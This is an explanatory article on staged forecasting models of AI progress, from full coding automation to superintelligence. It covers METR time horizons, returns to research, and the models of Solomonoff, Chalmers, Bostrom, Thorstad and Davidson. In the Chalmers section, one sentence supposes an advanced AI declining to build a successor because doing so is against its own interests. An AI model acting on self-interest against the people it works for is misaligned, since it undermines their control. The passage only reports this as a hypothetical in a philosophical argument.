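# Staged timeline models of AI progress, from human-level AI past the limits of human intelligence

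## What a staged timeline model is

A staged timeline model forecasts AI progress by dividing the path to very capable AI into milestones and estimating the time between them. A typical sequence starts with AI that can do all the programming at an AI company, continues with AI that can do all the company's research, and ends with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Forecasters use "timelines" to mean when the first major milestone will arrive, and "takeoff" to mean the period from then to superintelligence. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published an early list of milestones in 1985. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a prominent current example from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the AI 2027 scenario.

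### Why forecasters split the path

People use "human-level AI" to refer to several events, which may be decades apart. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer for when machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047, while for the full automation of human labour it was 2116. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that full automation requires the economy to adopt the machines as well as engineers to build them. They also report that rewording the question without changing the definition can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. People who give a single date for human-level AI need to specify which event they mean, but they often don't.

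The other reason for stages is that AI helps to build AI. If humans did all the research, a forecaster could estimate the time between two milestones from past trends. Once AI writes the code, and later chooses the experiments, the same progress takes less time, and how much less depends on which kinds of work AI has taken over. So it makes sense to start a new stage when AI takes over a new kind of work. The AI Futures Project divides its model this way, with boundaries at the full automation of coding and then of research, though it uses the same formulas throughout.

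### From human-only time to dates

The basic calculation divides the time human researchers would need to complete a stage without AI help, called the human-only time, by how much AI speeds up progress. As an invented example, suppose AI that can do all coding arrives in January 2028, and the human-only time to get from there to AI that can do all research is eight years. If AI makes progress four times as fast throughout the stage, the stage lasts two years and ends in January 2030. If the next stage, to superintelligence, has a human-only time of 30 years and a speedup of 20, it lasts a year and a half and ends in mid-2031, so the two stages together take three and a half years instead of 38.

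In practice the speedup rises during a stage. Suppose it starts at 2 and goes up by 1 with each human-year of progress, reaching 10 after all eight. The stage then takes about 1.6 years, compared with four years at the starting speed and 0.8 at the final one. The first half of the work takes about two thirds of that time, because AI helps least early on. An error about the early speedup therefore changes the length of the stage more than an error of the same size about the late one.

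Speedup here means faster progress, not more productive staff. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that progress at Anthropic, a leading AI company, is now about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate because of AI. They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making every employee 1.7 times as productive. Labour is only one input to research, and a faster programmer may still have to wait for a free computer.

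An expert survey gives dates without the reasoning behind them, so a reader who disagrees can't find the assumption to change. A single-trend extrapolation includes its reasoning, but the reasoning is thin. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's operations per second and projected when computers would match it. In 1988 he predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. A staged model also accounts for the feedback from AI to AI research, but this requires many more parameters, and the AI Futures Project admits that most of its own are intuitive guesses. When it rebuilt its model in 2025, its median date for full coding automation moved three to five years later, more because of changes to the model than new evidence. That is a good reason to give these models' structure more attention than their dates.

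### Compute, software and research taste

Compute is processing power. An AI company uses training compute to produce a model and experiment compute to run the trials in which researchers test ideas. A growing share of compute runs the AI systems that do the research work. Staged models count these uses separately because a company can copy an AI worker at will, while each experiment still occupies chips.

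Nearly everything else that improves AI counts as software: the design of the network, the training method, the data, and the tools around the finished model. Software efficiency is the performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute. If a new method reaches last year's performance with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the doubling time for language models at roughly six months. This is a compromise between an estimate of about eight months for training, which leaves out some improvements, and one of about four months for running costs, which include savings unrelated to software.

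Effective compute is compute multiplied by software efficiency. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate its growth from three factors. Each year, compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year. They also cite an estimate of sixfold for algorithms, which would raise the total to more than twentyfold. Tenfold annual growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion over a decade.

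Effective compute is convenient because a forecaster can place every milestone on one scale and estimate when it will be reached. But it is a simplification, because some software advances reduce the compute needed for existing abilities while others create new abilities, and Forethought concedes that the line between them is blurry. For example, OpenAI made ChatGPT by adapting an existing model, GPT-3.5, for conversation, and it's hard to say what multiple of compute would have been equivalent.

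Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. It matters in staged models because compute for experiments is limited. An AI that codes perfectly lets a company set up experiments faster, but eventually the company has more experiments ready than its chips can run. Better taste lets it learn more from each one. The AI Futures Project therefore gives coding and taste separate stages, and expects that if AI progress ever drives further AI progress without extra compute, improving taste will be the main cause.

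### METR's time horizon

None of this measures how close current AI is to the first milestone. To estimate that, forecasters have relied heavily on the 50% time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. There is also an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

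For example, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest some of the time. The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 worked alone, and AI systems usually finish such tasks several times faster than people. It also doesn't cover all two-hour work, because the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, are self-contained, and have answers that a program can check. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire with no knowledge of the project could do in two hours.

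METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. At that rate, it would take a little over four years to grow from one hour to one working month. More recent progress has been faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the plot that METR replaced in November 2026.

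The slope of METR's time horizon trend looks solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is little more than one doubling, so it shifts a forecast by months. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

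Measurement also gets harder as models become more capable. In May 2026, METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's November update, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that one of these tasks required models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

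*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a sharper objection. Naam compares extrapolations of METR's measure with company data on real research work and finds that, at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. If the gap stayed constant, it would amount to about five doublings, or a delay of 20 months at the recent pace. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening, and in that case the extrapolations also get the growth rate for real work wrong.

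A further difficulty for staged models is deciding what time horizon amounts to full automation of coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubt that any finite horizon does, and have since added other measures, including how much AI speeds up software engineers. Even their earlier model did more than extend METR's trend line. A plain extension leaves out AI's effect on research, any slowdown in the growth of compute, and the possibility that later doublings come more easily than earlier ones.

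### Diminishing returns and the parameter r

Research tends to get harder as it goes on, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. Staged models represent this with a parameter called r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, which is all the work done so far. If one doubling of effort doubles software, r is 1. If it quadruples software, r is 2, and if it improves software by only 41%, which is half a doubling, r is 0.5.

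The formula behind it comes from the economist Charles Jones. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* writes it as

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

where A is the level of software, E is research effort at a given moment and θ sets the overall pace. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find as software improves. The exponent λ describes how well extra effort at one moment pays off: at λ = 1, twice the researchers make progress twice as fast, and below 1 they partly get in each other's way. The parameter r is λ divided by β.

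While humans do the research, r only affects how fast progress is. Once AI does all of it, r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, because better software now means more research effort. This example assumes that the number of chips is fixed, λ is 1 and the first doubling of software takes 12 months. If r is 2, each further doubling needs 1.41 times as much work as the last. The AI workforce does twice as much work a month after the first doubling, so the second takes 1.41/2 times as long, or about eight and a half months. If r is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much work as the last, so the second takes twice as long as the first, even though the workforce is twice as productive.

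| Value of r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.83 | 12 months | 13.8 | 15.9 | 18.4 | 21.2 |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 |

The row for 0.83 is Epoch AI's estimate for Stockfish, a chess program whose developers log every test and gain. The estimate has a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could plausibly be above 1. In four other areas of software, including computer vision, Epoch AI's median estimates exceed 1, but each rests on a single data point. For the whole US economy, it reports figures of about 0.3. Forethought argues that r for AI software is probably above 1, because efficiency has been growing faster than the number of researchers. These data are thin for such an important parameter, and the essay *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*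 attributes the experts' disagreement to this lack of data.

The simple version also treats thinking as the only input. If software progress depends on experiments that need chips, a bigger AI workforce will achieve less than the table implies. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that extra AI labour has already brought a speedup of about two without hitting this limit. In Davidson's view, that rules out the strongest form of the objection, but a bottleneck could still appear later.

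Automation could still be fast and harmful if r is below 1. Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster, even if progress never accelerates after that. Companies will also keep buying chips. If compute doubles every year and r is 0.5, the same formula gives a software growth rate that settles at one doubling per year, whereas with a fixed supply of chips, software progress would become very slow.

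### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The row for r = 1 is exponential growth: the doubling time stays constant. Ten years of yearly doublings multiply the starting level by about a thousand, and the curve never reaches infinity at any date. The row for r = 2 is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises with the level. Its doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into 41 months. At that point the equation gives an infinite value, which is what the word "singularity" means in mathematics. (People also use it loosely for any very rapid takeoff.)

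No real quantity becomes infinite. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend the curve into an S shape long before the date when the model reaches infinity, as they do in other finite systems. A forecaster can learn from a hyperbolic model that progress may accelerate for a while, but how long depends on how far the quantity can rise above its starting point.

### Human limits and the limits of any intelligence

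The limits of human intelligence are the best that humans can do, while the limits of intelligence are the best that any mind or machine can do. In chess, for example, the best programs passed the best human players years ago and have kept improving, but no player can do better than perfect play, which is determined by the game itself. Forecasters disagree about whether the human limit means the best individual, the best organisation or all of civilisation.

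Superintelligence lies between the two limits. In the last stage of the AI Futures Model, AI surpasses the best humans and levels off at the upper limit. Genewein and colleagues describe the upper limit using Universal AI, a mathematical theory of ideal intelligence, and add that even an AI well beyond human level might be unable to cure ageing or build nanobots that reshape matter at will. The distance between the two limits strongly affects takeoff. If the upper limit is only a few doublings above the best humans, even a high r produces a short burst of progress and then a plateau. Nobody has measured that distance, so modellers have to guess it.

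## Early staged accounts: Solomonoff, Chalmers and Bostrom

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that would far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow, with ultraintelligent machines designing all later ones. His argument goes straight from the first such machine to the explosion and gives no stages or rate of progress.

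### Solomonoff's milestones and the infinity point

Ray Solomonoff added the stages and the rate twenty years later. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) listed seven milestones, only the first of which had been reached.

| Milestone | What it marks | Solomonoff's timing |
|---|---|---|
| A | The start of modern AI research, at a summer study group at Dartmouth | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving, including creative problem solving | 1 to 50 years from 1985, more likely 2 to 25 |
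| C | A machine that can do useful work on improving itself | 5 to 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it reads | 5 to 10 years after B |
| E | A machine near human level at solving problems in its own fields, such as mathematics and science | A few years after C and D |
| F | A machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community | About 10 years after E |
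| G | A machine with many times that capacity | About 11 years after F |

Together the intervals put milestone G anywhere from the early 2020s to the 2070s. Most of the spread comes from milestone B, which Solomonoff considered the main bottleneck. He thought too few people worked on general theory and that the commercial success of expert systems (programs that apply many facts about one field) was drawing graduate students away from it.

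AI hasn't developed in this order. Today's models read English easily, and Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Developers built these systems by training large networks on data, without first working out a general theory of problem solving. Solomonoff did allow that something superficially like milestone E might arrive without such a theory.

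Getting from E to F mostly requires buying hardware. Solomonoff estimated that at most several thousand creative people were behind advances in computer science, and he treated 10,000 machines as equal to the whole community. Training the first machine would be expensive, but copying its memory into a second would cost very little. He guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985 and that the price would halve every four years. At that rate, 10,000 machines would cost $100 billion in 1985 and, after ten halvings, about $100 million in 2025.

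But computer scientists are the people who make computing cheaper. If machines doubled the size of the community, Solomonoff reasoned, the price would halve every two years instead of every four. He wrote this feedback as two equations:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx \qquad\qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = Ac$$

c is the size of the community, counting people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is annual spending on machines, in units where R = 1 would buy enough machines each year, at the starting price, to match the original community. If the community stayed at its original size, x should double every four years, so A is (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733.

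To solve the equations, divide the first by the rate of change of x, which is Acx. This gives dc/dx = R/(Ac), and integrating from the starting point gives Rx = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Putting that back into the first equation removes x:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A}{2}\left(c^2 - 1\right) + R$$

The squared term makes the growth hyperbolic. Once c is large, doubling it roughly quadruples the amount it grows in a year, and for any positive R it reaches infinity after a finite time

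$$T = \int_1^{\infty} \frac{dc}{\frac{A}{2}\left(c^2 - 1\right) + R}$$

In his main case, Solomonoff assumes a budget of $10 million a year, starting when a community of machines costs $100 million, so R, the ratio of the yearly budget to that cost, is 0.1. The integral gives 11.0 years (he printed 11.11) for T, the time from that date to the "infinity point", which puts the point in 2036. T is 4.5 years with ten times the budget and 21.4 years with a tenth of it, so a hundredfold difference in spending moves the date by only about 17 years.

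The feedback has very little effect at first. The table compares Solomonoff's main case with one in which spending is the same but the price keeps halving every four years.

| Size of the community | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the original | 5.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 10 times | 9.8 years | 16.2 years |
| 100 times | 10.9 years | 29.7 years |

After five years, the two columns would be hard to tell apart. With feedback, the community then takes only about a year to grow from ten times its original size to a hundred times.

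Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and he claimed only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years, which he counted as reaching milestone G. He was least sure of his assumption that the price of computing would keep falling steadily. That fall had already required several new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and his belief that more would be discovered was only "a faith based on performance of the past".

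The price of computing power fell much faster than Solomonoff assumed. Genewein and colleagues trace 1.5-fold annual growth in computing power per dollar back six decades. Over 40 years, that rate compounds to a factor of roughly 11 million, compared with Solomonoff's thousand, and would have brought the cost of his 10,000 machines down to about $9,000 in 2025. Since $9,000 could not buy the equivalent of the computer science community, either his guess about the brain's computing power was far too low or hardware was never the main obstacle.

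Solomonoff added in an afterword that his brain figure might be three to ten times too low. He also thought his estimate of the machine needed to match the community was too high by at least the same factor. He reasoned that a machine with n times the capacity should do much more than n times as much science, because its parts can share everything they know, while human colleagues have to talk to each other. Most later models assume it would do less than n times as much.

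### Chalmers's argument from AI to AI++

In Solomonoff's equations, machines become cheaper and more numerous but need not become more intelligent than the first one. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, credits Solomonoff with the idea of a "speed explosion", in which faster machines design faster machines. He distinguishes this from an intelligence explosion, in which each machine is more intelligent than its designer, and either could happen without the other.

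Chalmers defines three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far above that person as that person is above a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long, meaning within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, meaning within decades.
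3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, again within decades.

Each premise is conditional on the absence of "defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. If all three premises hold, AI++ will arrive within centuries unless a defeater prevents it. Chalmers deliberately chose loose time limits. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had expected one between 2005 and 2030. Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he gave better than even odds of it before 2100. He thought hardware trends were a poor guide for forecasts because software was the bottleneck.

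Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it on a computer. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. An opponent could reply that evolution needed enormous luck, or that some brain processes aren't mechanical. Chalmers considers both replies unlikely but doesn't rule them out.

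The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is a good example, because a developer can improve the algorithm or train for longer. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, and brain emulation may not be either, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Emulations could still help by running fast or in large numbers and finding an extendible method.

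The third premise is the intelligence explosion itself, and it depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. Chalmers also considers gains that shrink from 10% to 5%, then to 2.5%, and so on, so that an infinite number of generations adds only about 21% in total. Toby Walsh makes the same point in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016): if each improvement is half the size of the last, an AI can improve itself forever without exceeding twice its original intelligence.

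Each generation must be able to build a better one, and the gains must not dwindle and must come quickly. In Chalmers's example, designing a successor takes two years of thinking, and each successor is 10% more intelligent and thinks twice as fast. The generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, so an infinite number of them fit into four years. Physics rules that out, but a limit on speed alone would make little difference. Suppose speed stopped rising at about a thousand times the starting rate, which it reaches after ten generations. Each further generation would then take 17 hours, and the other 39 needed for a hundredfold gain in intelligence would take four weeks.

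The example works only if designing a successor requires nothing but thought. If each generation also had to wait three months for new chips or a training run, 49 generations would take at least 12 years, however fast the designers were.

Chalmers offers one piece of evidence for proportionality. He says the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. He admits that diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle to the argument. He also points out that the result depends on how intelligence is measured, since the logarithm of a measure that explodes may not itself explode.

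This is partly why he restates the argument without the word "intelligence". The restated argument requires only an ability, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of the same ability, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. The link could be weak. AI might become extraordinarily good at writing AI software without improving much at science or diplomacy.

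Chalmers divides defeaters into two kinds. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a war that destroys the technology or a shortage of energy. Motivational defeaters are cases where people or AI systems could build the next generation but choose not to, or prevent others from doing so. He considers motivational defeaters the most likely reason for an explosion not to happen. For example, an AI+ might see that creating a more intelligent successor was against its own interests. When he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the government wouldn't try to prevent an explosion, because a foreign power might then get there first.

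### Bostrom's baselines and rate equation

Chalmers sets out clear steps but says almost nothing about how long they take. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) concentrates on that question. He begins the takeoff at the "human baseline", the ability of a representative adult with the information sources and technology available in a developed country. The takeoff ends with "strong superintelligence", which is vastly beyond the "civilisation baseline", the combined intellectual ability of all humanity. Bostrom fixes both baselines at their 2014 levels, so they don't rise as people get better tools.

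The takeoff may also include a "crossover", after which the AI's own work contributes more to its improvement than everyone else's. The level of ability at which this happens depends on how much work others are doing. An AI with a large human team behind it would have to become more capable than one with a small team before its own work contributed more than theirs.

Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. A slow takeoff would give governments time to try out responses and negotiate treaties. In a fast one, the outcome would depend on preparations people had already made.

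The speed depends on two quantities. Optimisation power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving the AI, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how strongly the AI resists improvement, or how much effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. Writing I for intelligence, O for optimisation power and ℛ for recalcitrance:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{\mathcal{R}}$$

O is the sum of the contributions from the AI, the project building it and the rest of the world. At the crossover, the AI's contribution overtakes the other two combined. Bostrom admits the equation is only qualitative until someone decides how to measure its terms, but he works through two cases.

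In the simpler one, recalcitrance is a constant, k, and the AI does all the work of improving itself, so O equals I. The equation becomes dI/dt = I/k, which gives exponential growth with a doubling time of k ln 2, or about 0.69k. Bostrom doesn't commit to a value for k, but says the doubling time might be only seconds in some scenarios.

The other case has falling recalcitrance. Bostrom supposes that before the crossover people put in a constant effort, c, and that this doubles the AI's capability every 18 months, roughly in line with past progress in hardware and software. With constant effort, going from 100 to 200 takes no longer than going from 1 to 2, although the gain is a hundred times as large. So recalcitrance must be falling in proportion to 1/I. At the crossover the AI contributes as much as the people do, and from then on

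$$\frac{dI}{dt} = (c + I)\,I$$

Since I equals c at the crossover, the time to reach n times that level is (1/c) ln(2n/(n + 1)), where 1/c is about 26 months. The table compares this with constant recalcitrance, with k chosen to give the same 18-month doubling time.

| Capability, relative to the crossover | Constant recalcitrance | Falling recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 18 months | 7.5 months |
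| 10 times | 5 years | 15.5 months |
| 100 times | 10 years | 17.7 months |
| 1,000 times | 15 years | 17.97 months |

In the right-hand column, capability becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom expects physical limits, if nothing else, to end the pattern before then, and says both cases are only illustrations.

The names of the two cases can be misleading. Constant recalcitrance corresponds to r = 1, and any r above 1 counts as falling recalcitrance, even if research is getting harder in the ordinary sense. Bostrom's 1/I pattern is the extreme case of falling recalcitrance, in which every doubling takes the same amount of work. Solomonoff makes the same assumption about the price of computing.

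Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance around the human baseline. Enough computers might already exist to run vast numbers of copies of the new AI, which he calls a "hardware overhang". There could also be a "content overhang" if an AI that had just learned to read with understanding went through the whole Library of Congress in a few weeks. He also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that the distance from a "village idiot" to Einstein looks large to people but is tiny on the scale of all possible minds. If so, AI would pass through the human range quickly.

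The overhangs look weaker now than they did in 2014. Developers already train language models on much of the internet and fill large data centres with chips to run them. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group on the book, objected that both overhangs had probably been used up already and could happen only once anyway. A one-off gain can shorten one stage of a takeoff without sustaining the acceleration.

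Bostrom's argument can hold without them, because optimisation power would rise anyway. A project that approached human level would attract money and staff, and after the crossover the AI would add more and more of its own effort. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one, but he doesn't rule out a slow one, since nobody knows how recalcitrance behaves in this region.

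### Thorstad's objection and the replies

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) grants that AI may approach human intelligence but disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments require growth to stay fast while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude, and Thorstad points out that rapid growth often stops well short of that. For example, world population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model published in 1960 projected that it would become infinite in 2026. The United Nations now expects it to level off at about 11 billion.

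He thinks a claim this unusual needs very strong evidence, and that most of the evidence is against it. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Computer chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but only because the industry kept adding labour and capital while research productivity fell eighteenfold. Chips are also close to physical limits, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

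Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those 50 years.

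He then applies this to Chalmers and Bostrom. Chalmers's Turing example comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that proportionality would last through many generations. It also conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. According to a *Summary* of the paper on the EA Forum, a discussion site, Thorstad argues against Bostrom that the 18-month doubling doesn't fit the historical record. If larger and larger increases in hardware have produced smaller and smaller gains in intelligence, recalcitrance has been rising.

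Thorstad is right that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom gives much evidence for sustained growth, but diminishing returns don't rule it out. In his own example, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, at the usual rate of once every two years. The research effort behind each doubling grew eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. Transistor counts therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, which makes r about 5, far above the threshold of 1. An eighteenfold fall in research productivity is thus compatible with explosive growth, though the calculation leaves out capital, which chip research needs in huge amounts and AI researchers couldn't supply through research alone.

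The argument from performance depends on the choice of scale, as Chalmers had warned. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad invited his critics to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially. A year later METR published its time horizon, although equal ratios on that scale don't represent equal steps in difficulty. For a staged model, it is more useful to know how much faster AI research goes when the AI gets better, which neither chess ratings nor transistor counts can show.

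The main published reply is *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson. They argue that a weak version of the hypothesis is much easier to defend than a strong one and nearly as worrying for AI safety. Their mathematical model of when strong growth would occur assumes that doubling the number of copies of an AI researcher roughly doubles the research they do. A commenter on the EA Forum objected that the copies would share the same blind spots. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies could retrain and come up with new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to settle for less and less talented ones.

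## Davidson's model: from 20 to 100 percent automation

Two years before that reply, Davidson built a numerical model of takeoff for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) estimates that it would take about three years to go from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive work to AI that could automate all of it, and less than a year to go from there to superintelligence. Bostrom had started the takeoff at human level, but Davidson thought the period before that mattered more, because AI would already be changing the economy and speeding up research.

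Davidson defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. His model originally put AGI at about 2040, but updated inputs move that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Later forecasters kept much of the model's structure.

### What the percentages mean

A cognitive task is any part of a job that the brain does or that someone could do remotely. The full text, *Takeoff speeds report*, gives the example of a plumber, whose cognitive tasks include working out what is wrong and choosing how to fix it. Each task counts in proportion to what people earned by doing it in 2020. AI can "readily" do a task if organisations could profitably use AI for it within a year of making that a priority. To automate the task, they also need enough compute to replace everyone who does it. An AI that can do half of all tasks replaces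 very few people if there are only enough chips to run one copy.

At the 20% milestone, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, a fifth of what the world pays for labour. Davidson admits the threshold is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

It would be hard to tell when AI had reached the 20% milestone. The AI Futures Project put the revenue of the leading AI companies at roughly $20 billion in late 2025, which is 0.2% of $10 trillion. But the milestone depends on what AI could do if companies adopted it, so low revenue doesn't show that the milestone is far away.

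### The compute needed for full automation

Davidson based his compute requirement on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, which estimated how much compute it would take to train a neural network comparable to the human brain and when someone would be able to pay for it. The report's median forecast for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution was 2050. Davidson raised the requirement tenfold because automating all cognitive work is harder. His median requirement is 10³⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps) with 2020 algorithms.

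A common estimate is that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, or about 10²⁴ over the first 30 years of life. Davidson's median is a trillion times that. His estimate starts from the brain, but most of the figure comes from assumptions about how much less efficiently a network learns. One of these is the "horizon length", or how long the network must spend processing each piece of training data. Raising it from ten seconds to a month multiplies the figure by more than 100,000.

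No other parameter affects the length of takeoff as much. Davidson also ran the model with a median requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP. This moved the median date for full automation from 2043 to 2033 and shortened the time from 20% to 100% automation from 2.9 years to 1.7.

### The gap between 20% and 100%

Davidson's best guess is that full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective training compute as 20% automation. If full automation takes 10³⁶ FLOP, for example, AI reaches 20% at 10³² FLOP. He calls this ratio the effective FLOP gap and thinks it could be anywhere from 10 to 100 million.

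The evidence for the size of the gap is indirect. OpenAI used about 300 times as much compute to train GPT-3 as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about 100,000-fold. Brain size suggests a smaller gap. A 10% larger brain goes with about five more IQ points, so a tenfold increase would bring about 120. If a network ten times as large needs 100 times as much training compute, the gap is only a hundredfold. Davidson calls this extrapolation heroic, and it doesn't account for how AI can be very good at some tasks while failing at others that people find no harder.

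Partial automation also has practical difficulties, which could make the gap smaller. If a company has to reorganise a job before AI can do a fifth of it, AI that is good enough to be worth the trouble may be almost good enough to do the whole job.

If the requirement for 100% automation stays fixed, a larger gap makes takeoff slower but brings AGI sooner, because AI reaches 20% earlier and has longer to help with the research. Someone who expects a gradual takeoff should therefore expect an earlier one, unless they also think AGI is harder to build.

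### How automating some tasks speeds up the rest

The model divides research into many tasks and combines them with a standard production function from economics. In simplified form, it is

$$Y = \left(x\,a^{\rho} + (1-x)\,h^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where Y is the research done per year and x is the share of tasks that AI does. The amount of work that AI puts into each of its tasks is a, and the amount that people put into each of theirs is h. Without AI, h and Y are both 1. The parameter ρ describes how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. Davidson's best guess is −0.5, which means it makes up for it poorly.

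Suppose AI takes over half the tasks. People concentrate on the other half, so h rises to 2. If AI does only as much per task as people do, Y is also 2. If there is no limit on AI work, the first term disappears and Y is 8. In general, automating a fraction x of tasks speeds up research by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x) and at most 1/(1 − x)³. Most of the speedup comes late, when few tasks are left to hold up the others. Automating 20% of tasks makes research 1.25 to 2 times as fast, and automating 75% makes it 4 to 64 times as fast.

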